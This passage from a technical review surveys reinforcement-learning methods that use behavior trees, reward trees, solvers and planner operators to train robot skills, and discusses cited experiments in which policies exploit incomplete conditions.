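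Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, did the opposite of Rietz and colleagues, who added constraints late. They trained a policy with a safety filter and then removed the filter. Because the filter corrects each unsafe command, the policy can keep proposing unsafe commands whose consequences never occur. The agent had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional world with randomly placed obstacles, and they tested each policy in 1000 such worlds.

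With the filter in both training and testing, the agent succeeded 98.8% of the time. When the filter was removed for testing, the same policy succeeded 38.7% of the time. A policy trained and tested without the filter succeeded 51.4% of the time, so training with the filter made the agent worse at avoiding obstacles on its own.

To address this, Yang and colleagues added a reward term that penalizes the policy whenever the filter has to correct it. A policy trained with both the filter and this term succeeded 92.7% of the time when run without the filter. Training with the reward term alone gave 91.9%, so the term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

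Penalties therefore had a similar benefit in both experiments. Rietz and colleagues' penalty-trained skills lost almost no performance when the constraints were added, and Yang and colleagues' penalized policy lost little when the filter was removed. Rietz and colleagues keep their mask on in the finished tree and do not report how the constrained skills perform without it. Their performance without it matters if the skills are reused in another tree, because the mask comes from the tree's conditions and the order of its skills. A Move skill that never learned to hold on to a box, because the mask always blocked dropping it, might drop the box in a new tree that does not check Have Item.

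## Experiments on skills that leave the next skill in a bad state

Penalties and progress constraints protect conditions that are already true. They do not help when a skill meets its postcondition and breaks no other condition, but ends in a state that the next skill handles badly. Kartašev and Ögren address this problem in their 2023 paper, published in a robotics journal in 2024. Rietz and colleagues distinguish it from the undoing of earlier steps.

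### Two doors to the next room

Kartašev and Ögren begin with an agent in a grid of two rooms connected by two doors. The agent has to leave room 1 and walk to object A in room 2, and it has one skill for each part. Each skill takes the shortest path to its own goal. When the agent starts in the lower half of room 1, the first skill leaves by the lower door, which is nearer, and the second skill then needs 11 steps to reach A, compared with 2 from the upper door.

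If the lower door is *a* steps from the start and the upper door is *b* steps, the whole trip takes *a* + 11 steps through the lower door or *b* + 2 through the upper. The upper door is therefore better whenever it is less than 9 steps farther away. But both doors satisfy the first skill's postcondition, being in room 2. The skill's reward depends only on how soon it gets there, so it picks the lower door even if the upper one is just one step farther.

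Erskine and Lehnert (2022), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks*, saw skills learn to leave the next skill in a bad state. In their maze, every room has two exits, one of which leads to a dead end. They trained a separate skill for each room and rewarded it for moving toward the far side. In the two-room maze, the skills soon reached a high success rate, which then declined to a final 54% as each skill refined its route and took the shorter, wrong exit more often.

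### The next skill's value as the completion reward

Kartašev and Ögren's remedy is to replace the fixed reward for completion with the next skill's value function, evaluated at the state in which that skill takes over. If *x*′ is that state, the first skill receives

γ *V*ₙₑₓₜ(*x*′)

on top of its ordinary reward for the last step. Suppose each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. *V*ₙₑₓₜ is then −11 at the lower door and −2 at the upper door, and the first skill takes the upper door exactly when the detour is shorter than 9 steps.

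The value of a state is the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. When a skill trains alone, a constant replaces the second term at the boundary. The remedy works because it restores the true value, which makes the first skill's problem the same as the corresponding part of the whole problem. Kartašev and Ögren prove in a lemma that if the designer solves the second skill's problem first and uses its optimal value function as the first skill's completion reward, the two skills together are as good as the best single policy for the whole task.

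The lemma makes three assumptions about the best overall policy:

- Every path it takes ends in the second skill's operating region, with a finite total reward.
- Once a path has entered that region, it never leaves.
- A path that starts in the first skill's region enters the second skill's region directly, without visiting any other part of the state space.

An optimal path from the first region therefore crosses the boundary exactly once. Because the assumptions cover every path, they also rule out chance failures. If an item occasionally slips off the suction cup even under the best policy, the warehouse robot has to go back to Grasp, and the lemma no longer strictly applies. The lemma also requires the exact value function, but training produces only an estimate.

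With more than two skills, the designer works backward from the last one, so that each value function includes the rewards of all later skills. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) similarly aims to have each skill end in states from which the robot is likely to complete all the remaining subtasks.

Working backward is awkward in practice because later skills usually train from states that earlier skills produce. Kartašev and Ögren train the first skill twice, first with a fixed completion reward and then with the value function of the next skill.

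Erskine and Lehnert's earlier method trains each skill to maximize a weighted sum of its own value estimate and the next skill's at every step, not only at the boundary. It raised success from 54% to 100% in the two-room maze and from 14% to 79% in the four-room maze. But the weight on the skill's own estimate had to be low (0.1 to 0.3) for two rooms and high (0.9) for four. With a weight of 0.5, success fell to 5% with two rooms and 0% with four. Kartašev and Ögren's method has no weight to tune.

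### The ball and the box

To test the remedy, Kartašev and Ögren built a simulation in which a ball has to push a box into a goal area along one edge of a platform. The attempt fails if either the ball or the box falls off. A skill called Move To controls the ball until it is within 2.5 box widths of the box, and then a skill called Push takes over. The ball has momentum, so it cannot stop immediately.

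Move To loses 0.001 per step and 1 for a failure. For reaching the box, it receives either a fixed reward of 1 or the value function of Push. Kartašev and Ögren used two versions of Push: a learned policy and a deliberately mediocre hand-written controller. The controller heads straight for a point on the far side of the box from the goal, then drives straight at the box. They trained only a value function for the controller. They ran each combination for 10,000 episodes, along with a single policy trained on the whole task.

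| Push skill | Completion reward for Move To | Success | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Fixed | 39.59% | 238 |
| Hand-written | Value function of Push | 96.69% | 276 |
| Learned | Fixed | 95.20% | 248 |
| Learned | Value function of Push | 99.86% | 204 |
| None (single policy) | None | 98.76% | 192 |

The first two rows used the same hand-written controller, so the gain of 57 percentage points came entirely from how the ball approached the box. During training with the fixed reward, the controller's results got worse as Move To got better. Kartašev and Ögren explain that Move To learned to arrive at high speed, in close to the minimum time, and the controller could not handle such starts. With the value function, Move To improved more slowly, but the controller's results kept improving.

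With the learned Push, failures fell from 480 to 14 in 10,000 episodes, and successful runs also became faster. Here a better approach to the box saved more time during the push than it added beforehand. The single policy failed 124 times, though in theory it should match the pair of skills that uses the value function. Kartašev and Ögren report no repeated training runs, so the small difference between the two may be due to luck in training.

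The 39.59% figure comes from a controller built to be fragile, so it is weak evidence of how often bad handovers make a real task fail. Kartašev and Ögren also point out that one learned policy can easily solve this task, and that the method is meant for trees with many skills.

### Gaming or an incomplete condition

The designer wanted the ball to arrive ready to push, but Move To brought it in too fast, so strictly speaking the skill gamed its condition. The incentive is the same as for the dropped item, because the skill earns the most reward by meeting its condition as fast as possible.

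Still, "incomplete condition" seems the better description, because the ball is near the box and whether its speed is a fault depends on the next skill. The same fixed reward led to 95.20% success with the learned Push and 39.59% with the hand-written one. Erskine and Lehnert give the example of a robot that grasps a knife by the blade, which is right for handing it to a person but wrong for cutting a cake. A cracked corner, however, is a fault whatever skill follows. A bad handover is also easier to notice than a cracked corner, because the task fails.

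Bad handovers also occur without any reward for speed. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot that picked a can off the floor but finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin it was carrying. From that pose, the next skill could not bring the can over the opening. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied skills learned from human demonstrations, so the skills had no postcondition reward to exploit. Their success rates ranged from 67% to 100% when they started from clean states taken from the demonstrations. When they ran one after another, the robot completed only one of ten household tasks. A failed handover therefore does not by itself show that a skill has learned a shortcut.

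### Adding a speed limit

A designer who knows that the ball arrives too fast can put a speed limit in the condition. Suppose Move To receives 1 for crossing the boundary below the limit and −1 for crossing above it. Slowing down for an extra 50 steps adds 0.05 in step penalties and, with γ = 0.99, shrinks the final reward to about 0.61. That is still far better than −1, so the best policy brakes. Kartašev and Ögren say that speed caused the failures. If so, the limit would fix them without a value function, but they did not test this.

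The limit should apply only when Push starts. If the tree rechecked the limit on every tick, it would stop Push as soon as the ball sped up to push the box.

A value function accounts for more than the speed limit does because it scores speed, direction and position together. The hand-written controller drives in a straight line to the far side of the box. If the ball enters on the side nearest the goal, that line may run through the box, and the ball may knock the box the wrong way even at low speed. A speed limit allows such starts, but the value function would score them lower if they often failed in training. The value function also weighs risk against delay, while a limit has to be either strict enough to waste time or loose enough to allow some bad starts.

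The two-door example has the same problem. Requiring the agent to leave by the upper door helps from most starting points but is wrong where that door is more than 9 steps farther away than the other.

Rui and colleagues tested a longer condition on their household robot. Their original check for a navigation skill accepted any position in the target area, and the stricter one also required the target to be within the arm's reach. With the stricter check, the robot solved one of ten tasks, up from none. It made 99 navigation attempts instead of 74, and the check flagged 35 handovers as not ready, up from 23. The robot solved a task that required switching on a radio, after the check made it move closer. With only one attempt per task, the difference could be chance. They also changed only the check and did not retrain the skills, which often failed to reach a position that would pass it.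 The experiment therefore does not show how well a longer condition would work as a training reward.

They propose, but have not tested, a separate readiness condition for each type of next skill. For example, the robot would have to be able to see and reach an object before picking it up, and to reach the handle before opening a door.

### What the next skill's reward does not measure

The next skill's value function reflects only what that skill's reward measures. Kartašev and Ögren suggest that their method could stop an indoor robot from arriving so fast that it hits an object or frightens a person. A collision that makes the next skill fail lowers the value function, but frightening a person lowers it only if someone has written a penalty for that into the next skill's reward. Erskine and Lehnert acknowledge the same limit in their method, which fails if the overall task needs a particular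 action and the next skill's estimate does not reflect that need.

The remedy can also help a later skill game its condition. Suppose Place has learned to drop the item. Its value function is highest in states from which it can drop the item soonest, for example with the arm stretched over the goal area. If Move trains on that value function, it learns to end in such a state. Place then drops the item sooner and more reliably, and the corner still cracks. This follows from how the reward works, but no experiment has tested it.

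The method also makes each skill depend on the skills that follow it. In the two-door example, a first skill tuned for object A does worse when the agent has to fetch object B, which is closer to the lower door. If the agent knows which object comes next, one policy can learn both cases. If it does not, Kartašev and Ögren suggest averaging the value functions, weighted by each successor's probability. For example, suppose A has a 30% chance of coming next, B is 2 steps from the lower door and 11 from the upper, and the reverse holds for A. The average remaining distance is then 4.7 steps from the lower door and 8.3 from the upper, so the agent should accept a detour of up to 3.6 steps to use the lower door, compared with 9 if B were certain. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) instead train skills for the worst possible sequence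 of later tasks, which requires no probabilities.

Changing one skill can also make the value functions of earlier skills out of date. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of learning with multiple skills, warns that estimates of where a skill can succeed that are learned from its past outcomes are sound only while its policy stays fixed. If a team retrains Push, it must re-estimate the value function and then retrain Move To and possibly every skill before it.

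Adapting the later skill to the earlier one avoids this. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it, starting each skill from states in which the previous one had succeeded. The full chain succeeded in 85.8% of attempts, and each skill's success rate in the chain was within 3 percentage points of its rate alone. They then kept these skills unchanged and trained a new Place skill to stack the cube on another cube, which succeeded in 71.6% of attempts.

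This approach may not work as well for long or complicated chains. In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) explain that a skill that learns to cope with more starting states also tends to end in a wider range of states, so the next skill has to cope with even more. They added a reward for ending near states from which the next skill had succeeded. In simulated four-step furniture assembly, this raised success from 0% to 56% for a chair and from 59% to 87% for a table, compared with adapting only the later skills.

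## Experiments in which the tree computes the reward

In the experiments so far, the tree decided which skill to run, and each skill learned from its own reward. A behavior tree can also compute the reward, in which case it is called a reward behavior tree. A single policy then controls the agent through the whole task, and at each tick the tree checks its conditions and returns a reward instead of choosing an action.

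When the tree computes the reward, the order of the steps, the alternatives and the safety conditions can all affect it. But a faulty condition anywhere in the tree can distort what the whole policy learns, so some studies from 2026 also check the conditions for faults.

### Rewards for progress and penalties for setbacks

Nicholas Potteiger and three colleagues at Vanderbilt University designed a reward behavior tree for tasks with several steps in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*. Each step, or subtask, has two conditions. One is true when the subtask is complete, and the other when the agent is near the object it needs. With two subtasks, the tree looks like this:

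```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Subtask 1 complete?
│  └─ Sequence
│     ├─ Approach object 1
│     └─ Use object 1
└─ Fallback
   ├─ Subtask 2 complete?
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ Approach object 2
      └─ Use object 2
```

The "approach" and "use" leaves track which stage the agent has reached, and each holds an action mask for that stage. They do not move the agent. A completion leaf adds a reward when its condition becomes true and subtracts a penalty when the condition becomes false again. An approach leaf does the same for nearness. The reward for a tick is the sum over all the leaves it reaches.

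In LockedRoom, one of the team's test worlds, an agent on a grid must open the door to the room containing a key, pick up the key, unlock another door and reach a goal. If it drops the key on the way, it loses some reward and the tick returns to the key's subtree, where the agent can earn the reward for picking up the key again. As in the toggling calculation, dropping the key on purpose gains the agent reward overall only if the penalty is too small.

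The Sequence at the top rechecks every finished subtask, including those that no longer matter. For example, the agent no longer needs the key once it has unlocked the door, but it is still penalized for dropping the key. Kartašev and colleagues' active constraint conditions leave out such subtasks.

### Checking the conditions with a solver

The Vanderbilt team had ChatGPT-5 write the conditions as logical formulas. They then checked the formulas with Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Given a symbolic model of the environment, Z3 can search for a run of the task that breaks a requirement. If it finds one, the pipeline sends the run to ChatGPT-5 and asks for a correction.

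| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completion | In every run that ends with the task complete, the subtask's completion condition is true at some step. |
| Non-triviality | *N* different runs exist in which the completion condition is never true, and *N* in which the nearness condition is never true. |
| Nearness | Whenever the completion condition becomes true, the nearness condition was true one step earlier. |
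| Persistence | *N* different runs exist that complete the task and in which every completion condition, once true, stays true. |

The completion check catches only conditions that are too strict, meaning those that stay false throughout a successful run. A condition that becomes true too early still passes. The non-triviality check rejects a condition that is always true but can accept one that is true in nearly every run.

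Program verification has a similar problem with trivial conditions. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write formal specifications for programs. A specification that requires nothing is easy to verify, so it can score higher than a meaningful one that fails verification. The training therefore gives trivial specifications a reward of zero.

The printed persistence formula is weaker than the requirement in the table. It requires the conditions to stay true only if the run completes the task, so any run that never completes the task satisfies it. But Z3 rejected a condition for failing to persist, so the software presumably also requires the run to complete the task.

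We can try the same checks on Item Placed, with "robot near the goal area" as the nearness condition and an item in the goal area as the overall goal. Every completed delivery makes Item Placed true, but many runs never make it true. The robot is near the goal area just before the item lands, and the item can stay where it is. Item Placed therefore passes every check, although it is also true for a dropped item with a cracked corner. The solver compares the written conditions only with one another and with the written goal, so it cannot detect the damage unless some formula includes it.

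The checks also cover only runs of 25 steps, while training episodes can last 100 to 500 steps, depending on the task. The solver's model matches the real dynamics of the grid worlds but simplifies those of the robot arm tasks. If Z3 finds no counterexample within 15 minutes, the pipeline treats the condition as correct. The slowest check in the study finished in about eight minutes.

The solver works with the true state of its model, whereas a robot has to estimate the state from sensors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for reward machines, which are finite-state machines that compute rewards. Most methods for learning these machines assume perfect event detection, but the paper's method uses sensor readings to estimate the probability that each event occurred. If a reward behavior tree treats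 sensor readings as correct, a false reading can give the policy a reward for a step that never happened.

### Two repairs

Z3 found a fault in the first LockedRoom condition, which checked only whether the door's state was "open". An agent standing in the doorway hides the door, and the software then records the door's state as −1, so the condition became false whenever the agent walked through. ChatGPT-5 changed the condition to "open or −1".

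The new condition was an improvement because the original would have penalized the agent for using the door it had just opened. The new condition is also looser, but this is harmless in this world because the agent can hide the door only by standing in the doorway, and it has to open the door to get there. On a robot with a camera, −1 might mean only that the door is out of view, so the robot could satisfy the condition by looking away.

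The other repair is harder to judge. In PickAndPlace2, a robot arm must grasp a block and move it to one of two targets. The task is complete when the block is within 5 cm of the correct one. Z3 found a run in which the block reached the target before the arm counted as near the subtask's object. ChatGPT-5 resolved this by increasing the distance thresholds.

A larger threshold makes the nearness condition true in more states and excludes no way of getting the block to the target, so the repair loosened the specification. The Vanderbilt team does not describe what the arm did in Z3's run, so it is unclear whether the repair also accommodated a shortcut. The arm may have carried the block normally, and the original threshold may have been too small. Or it may have pushed or thrown the block, which the larger threshold now accepts. Because the model is simplified, the run may even have been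 physically impossible.

A designer who wants the arm to carry the block could add to the completion condition that the gripper must be holding the block when it arrives. But if the model allows even one run in which the arm pushes the block to the target, that run completes the task without ever meeting the stricter condition, so the condition fails the completion check. To keep it, the designer would also have to change the overall goal. When the goal is too loose, the solver can therefore lead a designer to choose looser conditions.

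### Paying once or reacting to setbacks

The team compared their reactive reward with one that gives a reward for each subtask only once and does not account for setbacks. In PickAndPlace2, the one-time reward led to almost no successes, while the reactive reward gave success rates above 60%, both with and without action masks. These are averages over four training runs, and success means only that the block ended within 5 cm of the target.

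This is probably because the one-time reward gives the policy little incentive to hold on to the block. Suppose both rewards give 1 point for grasping the block, but only the reactive reward subtracts 1 for dropping it. A policy that grasps the block and immediately lets go then earns 0 under the reactive reward, but 1 under the one-time reward, the same as a policy that holds on. A Sequence with memory has the same weakness. Both versions also include a final reward for completing the task, which favors holding on, but an untrained policy rarely completes it. Policies trained on the final reward alone had almost no success in any of the team's tasks.

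A second experiment had less consistent results. In a grid world called DroneSupplier, the agent takes a key from a box and uses it to open a door. The team transferred the trained policies to AirSim, a realistic quadcopter simulator, and tested them over 100 episodes. AirSim does not support grasping, so the drone flew in AirSim while the grid world simulated the box, key and door.

| Reward in training | Success, no random drops | Success, random key drops |
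|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pay-once | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Reactive | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Reactive, with action masks | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With random drops, the pay-once reward did better than the reactive reward without masks, by 12 percentage points. This gap could be chance, since it is less than two standard errors with 100 episodes per method. More strangely, the pay-once policy's success rose from 5% to 57% when the task became harder.

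Random drops may hurt the reactive reward because the policy then loses reward for accidents. The agent drops the key with a probability of 0.05. If this applies at every step, it completes a 20-step trip without a drop only about 36% of the time. This does not explain why the policy trained with one-time reward improved. Results without masks also varied more during training, so some differences in the table may be due to chance. The evidence for reactive reward is therefore strong in PickAndPlace2 and in the deterministic AirSim test, but not in the test with random drops, where the gains came from the masks.

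*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) tests a hand-designed behavior tree that computes the reward in a simulated contest between an attacker and a defender of a computer network. It measures how often the attacker achieves its objective, separately from the tree's reward. Against one of two defenders, attackers trained on the tree's reward achieved their objective on 58% to 73% of time steps, compared with 3% to 24% for attackers trained on the benchmark's own reward.

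One version of the tree had an extra preparatory stage, which the attacker had to complete on at least three machines. Against one defender, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time with this stage and about 65% without it. Against the other defender, it succeeded over 40% of the time with the stage and never without it. A step that the designer considers useful can increase success in one setting and reduce it in another, and the tree's own reward would not show this.

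### Rewarding the margin of success

A yes-or-no condition gives the same reward for a narrow success as for a comfortable one. A temporal behavior tree can distinguish them. Its leaves contain formulas about a whole run, such as "eventually reach A" or "always avoid the hazard". Each formula has a robustness, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size shows by how much.

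Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use robustness as a reward in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*. In PointNav, one of their two test worlds, the agent has to come within 0.5 units of a target A and stay more than 0.5 units from every hazard. The robustness values are:

- for "eventually reach A", 0.5 minus the smallest distance to A so far;
- for "always avoid the hazards", the smallest distance to a hazard so far, minus 0.5;
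- for a Parallel that requires both, the smaller of the two values.

A Fallback takes the value of its best child. A Sequence splits the run in two at the point that best lets the first part satisfy the first child and the second part satisfy the second.

Let Φₜ be the robustness of the run up to step *t*. The main part of the reward is the change in robustness at each step,

*r*ₜ = α(γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

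where α sets the scale. With γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel when we add up the steps, and the total is α times the difference between the final and initial robustness. An agent therefore gains nothing by undoing progress and making it again.

This formula may not reward the agent for moving away from a hazard once it has violated a safety condition. If the agent passes 0.2 units from a hazard, the robustness of "always avoid the hazards" cannot rise above −0.3 for the rest of the run, and neither can the combined robustness. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty at every step during a violation, in proportion to the violation's size. With their default setting, the penalty for staying 0.2 units from the hazard is 0.15 per step.

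Parallel nodes have a similar problem. Suppose the agent has to reach both A and B, and the robustness is −3 for A and −2 for B. The combined value is the lower of the two, −3, so moving closer to B earns no reward. An extra term rewards progress on every child, and its total over a run doesn't depend on the policy. But the term was inactive in the main experiments, because every Parallel tested had a safety condition and the term was disabled for those.

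They also had to change how the tree describes repetition. The original version of temporal behavior trees has a node for "up to *n* repetitions", which suits monitoring a system. As a training goal it is trivial, because an agent that never starts the task satisfies it with zero repetitions. The new node requires *n* + 1 successful repetitions.

### When a larger margin is worse

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that, in a deterministic world, a policy that maximizes this reward always satisfies the tree if every starting state allows a run with a positive score. In a world with randomness, a less reliable policy can earn more. Suppose one policy always finishes with a robustness of 0.2, while another finishes with 0.5 in 60% of runs and −0.01 in the rest. The second policy fails 40% of the time but earns about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.2 for the first.

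The paper also proves that a policy's probability of success is at least its average robustness score divided by the best possible score. If the best possible score is 0.5, this lower bound is 40% for the policy that always succeeds and about 59% for the policy that succeeds 60% of the time, so a policy with a higher bound can succeed less often.

A large margin also indicates good performance only on what the tree measures. If Place learned from the distance between the item and the center of the goal area, dropping the item in the exact center would score higher than setting it down gently a little to one side.

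Krsmanović and Finkbeiner combined the reward with a curriculum that trains the policy on the tree's leaves before larger subtrees. They tested the method on tasks that require reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, in PointNav and a grid world called LetterWorld. The rates below are averages over 20 training runs.

| Method | LetterWorld | PointNav |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.85 | 0.64 |
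| Earlier robustness reward, no curriculum | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Full reward, no curriculum | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Curriculum, no safety term | 0.85 | 0.00 |

In LetterWorld, a collision ends the episode before the safety term can apply, so the gain from 0.74 to 0.85 comes from the curriculum. PointNav needs both the curriculum and the safety term. Its average is 0.64, but results varied widely between training runs. Eight of the 20 policies succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, and two never succeeded.

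The theory does not quite describe the results in the table, which use γ = 1 in the reward. The proofs apply exactly to the learning algorithm's objective only if γ equals the algorithm's discount factor, which was 0.995. With γ = 0.995, success in PointNav fell to zero.

A run counts as a success here if it has positive robustness under the same tree that supplies the reward. A policy that exploited a gap in the tree would therefore raise both its reward and its measured success rate.

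### Retries that erase a violation

*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) computes the reward by translating the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as the agent satisfies each leaf. If a leaf fails permanently, the net resets it so the agent can try again.

Retrying makes sense when the agent drops a key, but it changes the meaning of a safety condition. Suppose a leaf requires *a* to be true at every step, and *a* is true for two steps, false for one and true for two more. The run violates the condition, but the net resets the leaf and then reports success. Schmeil and colleagues give this example and prove that the net and the tree agree whenever no leaf can fail permanently.

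The penalty for a failed leaf was also small, at 1% of the reward for satisfying it, a value chosen by testing several. Each step had a separate penalty, to discourage policies that avoid failures by doing nothing. If ten nodes share a total reward of 1 and the limit is 500 steps, the penalty is 0.001 for a failure and 0.0018 for a step. A shortcut that breaks a condition therefore increases the total reward even if it saves only one step.

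The grouping of the steps also affects the reward. Suppose every Sequence divides its reward equally among its children. Three steps in one Sequence get a third each. If the designer puts the first two steps in their own Sequence, they get a quarter each and the last step gets half. Grouping the last two instead gives half to the first step. All three trees run the steps in the same order but give different rewards for skipping or rushing a step.

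In these experiments, rewards from the tree let a policy learn difficult mazes that it could not learn from the environment's own reward. The environment's reward was recorded separately, so the improvement does not depend on the net's reports of success.

### Conditions that never come into play

A policy can also satisfy a condition by avoiding the situation that the condition covers. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a grid with holes. The agent must reach the goal, avoid the holes and, if it steps on a certain square, later visit a reset square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, one visiting both squares and the other visiting neither. Both satisfy the specification, but only the first tests the reset rule.

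To detect this, Bacchiani calculates how many successful runs would still satisfy the specification if resetting were impossible. The reset rule made no difference in those runs. The same calculation would help with Huang and colleagues' rule against releasing an object too early, which a robot can satisfy by throwing the object if the software never registers the start of a placement.

Finding out whether a rule influenced training is harder. Weakening the rule, retraining the policy and comparing the old and new policies may not answer the question. Bacchiani proves that when the reward depends only on whether the specification is satisfied, any policy certain to satisfy the stricter specification is also optimal under the weaker one. If such a policy exists, the two training runs may produce the same policy even if the rule matters, or different policies by chance.

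### Adding information from demonstrations

Demonstrations can supplement the tree. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) starts with recorded runs, some of which violate the tree. An optimizer makes the smallest change to each faulty run that satisfies the tree. The learner then gets extra reward for moving closer to positions in the repaired runs and loses reward for straying too far from them. Like the robustness reward, these rewards depend on changes, so retracing the same path earns nothing extra.

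Their trees require a robot to reach its goal and stay there, whereas Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's "eventually reach A" remains satisfied if the agent leaves. In a task with two robots and two goals, their method and an expert-designed reward both had a 100% success rate, but their method's rate of costs from hazards was 47% lower. The tree also required the robots to avoid collisions, so "success" apparently covered only the goals, and the success rate alone would not have shown a difference between the two methods.

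Because the optimizer changes as little as possible, a repaired run can keep good behavior that no condition checks. If a person always lowered boxes gently, the repaired runs could preserve that even if the tree checked only the final position. Puranic and colleagues did not test this. Their demonstrations came from learned policies. In the robot tasks, those policies had been trained without a collision penalty, and the extra reward used only the robots' positions. A reward for gentle placement would also need the box's speed at landing.

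## Robot systems that train skills from a planner's stated effects

Robot planners describe each action with an operator. An operator has the same form as a row of the warehouse's action table, but it usually separates two kinds of effect. Add effects are facts the action makes true, such as Item Placed. Delete effects are facts it makes false, such as Have Item once the robot has let go. Researchers have used these effects as training goals for several years, and some of the resulting skills run on physical robots. As with a behavior tree's conditions, the goals are already written, because the planner needs the operators. The operators also show where each new skill fits in the plan.

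### Intended and actual effects

An operator describes what an action should do, but the policy behind it may do something else. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CABTO*, make this distinction formal for behavior trees. Each action has a model *h*, which lists the preconditions, add effects and delete effects that the planner assumes. Its policy π has its own three lists, for what it actually needs and changes. The action is consistent if

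pre(π) ⊆ pre(*h*), add(π) = add(*h*) and del(π) = del(*h*).

The policy may require fewer preconditions than the model lists, but it must change exactly the facts that the model specifies. For example, a policy that can put an apple in a drawer only when the drawer is open is inconsistent with a model that omits that precondition.

This definition rules out some side effects. If Place knocks another item out of the goal area and the tree has a condition for that item, the action is inconsistent because the policy deletes a fact that the model does not. But damage that the tree has no condition for, such as a cracked corner, does not make the action inconsistent, because the lists contain only facts for which the tree has a condition.

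The software's test is looser than the definition. It runs the policy once from a simulated scene in which the preconditions hold, and accepts it if the final state *s* satisfies

*s* ⊇ (pre(*h*) ∪ add(*h*)) \ del(*h*).

The test checks that every fact that should be true under the model is true, but it doesn't check that the facts that should have become false are false. Suppose Place's only add effect is Item Placed, which checks the item's position, and its only delete effect is Have Item. A robot passes if it holds the item over the goal area and never lets go. The test also doesn't check facts that are missing from the model, so a robot that knocks the other item away passes too. One successful run is enough to pass, so a policy that works in 40% of scenes has a 40% chance of passing.

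A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes a short control program as the policy for each action. If several programs fail, the vision-language model compares images from before and after the runs and revises the action model. Cai and colleagues tested this repair step on five faulty action models, with ten trials each and at most three rounds of feedback.

| Action | Fault in the model | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback |
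|---|---|---|---|
| Put in container | Does not require an open container | 40% | 80% |
| Stack | Does not require a clear lower object | 30% | 70% |
| Lift with two arms | Does not require the second arm to hold the box | 80% | 90% |
| Pick | Does not verify that the object is within reach | 50% | 90% |
| Put | Does not delete the object's old location | 20% | 40% |
| Average | | 44% | 74% |

Feedback from failed runs also raised the average success rate of the control programs across five basic actions from 44% to 62%. Place succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and Open in 4 of 10. GPT-4o produced action models that covered every task in a set 50% of the time without feedback from the planner and 90% of the time with it.

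These are good results for detecting actions that do not work, but the repair step starts only after a failure. If a program achieves the stated effects roughly, it passes the test and is never repaired. The programs also did not learn from a reward, and all the experiments ran in simulation, so the results do not show what training on the stated effects would produce.

A designer can also loosen an effect in advance. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning-Based Skill Insertions for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes learned skills whose operators specify that an object will be "Around" a position instead of exactly at it. The looser effect makes the operator more accurate for planning, but a reward based on it would accept more final states.

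### Rewards built from operators

Cheng and Xu (2022), in *LEAGUE*, trained skills by reinforcement learning to achieve their operators' effects. In principle, the reward could be the effect itself. In practice, they used distance-based rewards from the simulator, which they say made learning more efficient. For Pick, whose effect is Holding, the reward is

1 − tanh(10*d*),

where *d* is the distance in meters between the centers of the gripper and the object. A motion planner first brings the gripper to about 4 cm above the object, where the reward is about 0.62. It rises to 1 as the centers meet, whether or not the gripper closes. The distance term is there to speed up learning, so it is not evidence that Cheng and Xu found the effect itself incomplete.

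Their success test is stricter than CABTO's. After a skill runs, every fact that was true beforehand must still be true unless the operator deletes it. Planners usually handle the frame problem by assuming that unmentioned facts stay the same, but here the software checks that assumption. If the robot inserts a second peg and knocks the first one out of its hole, the skill fails.

A failed skill gets more training, but its policy receives information only about the robot and the objects named in its operator. The policy for the second peg therefore cannot react to the position of the first. Cheng and Xu acknowledge that hiding the other objects may not always work, for example when exploration has unintended consequences.

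The system scored 0.94 for stowing two hammers in cabinets and 0.87 for inserting two pegs, where 1 means that every stage of the task is complete. The same skills also worked for new goals without further training, scoring 0.90 and 0.73 with the hammers and 0.53 and 1.00 with the pegs. This reuse is one of the main benefits of training skills around operators. On a physical Franka arm, the system stacked three cubes in 8 of 10 attempts and stowed two objects in 6 of 10. Cheng and Xu attribute the failures to problems such as hidden camera markers and slipping objects, but do not report contact forces or damage in the successful runs.

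A comparison agent that learned the hammer task without the planner did take one shortcut. It gripped the hammer by the head, which stopped the hammer from slipping but also kept it from fitting into the drawer. Like the bad handovers between skills, this shortcut blocked a later step.

*Continual Robot Learning via Language-Guided Skill Acquisition* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to this system that uses a language model to write both the operators and the distance-based rewards. The new system outperformed the baselines in six simulated domains and also ran on a physical robot.

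### When a kept condition earns too much

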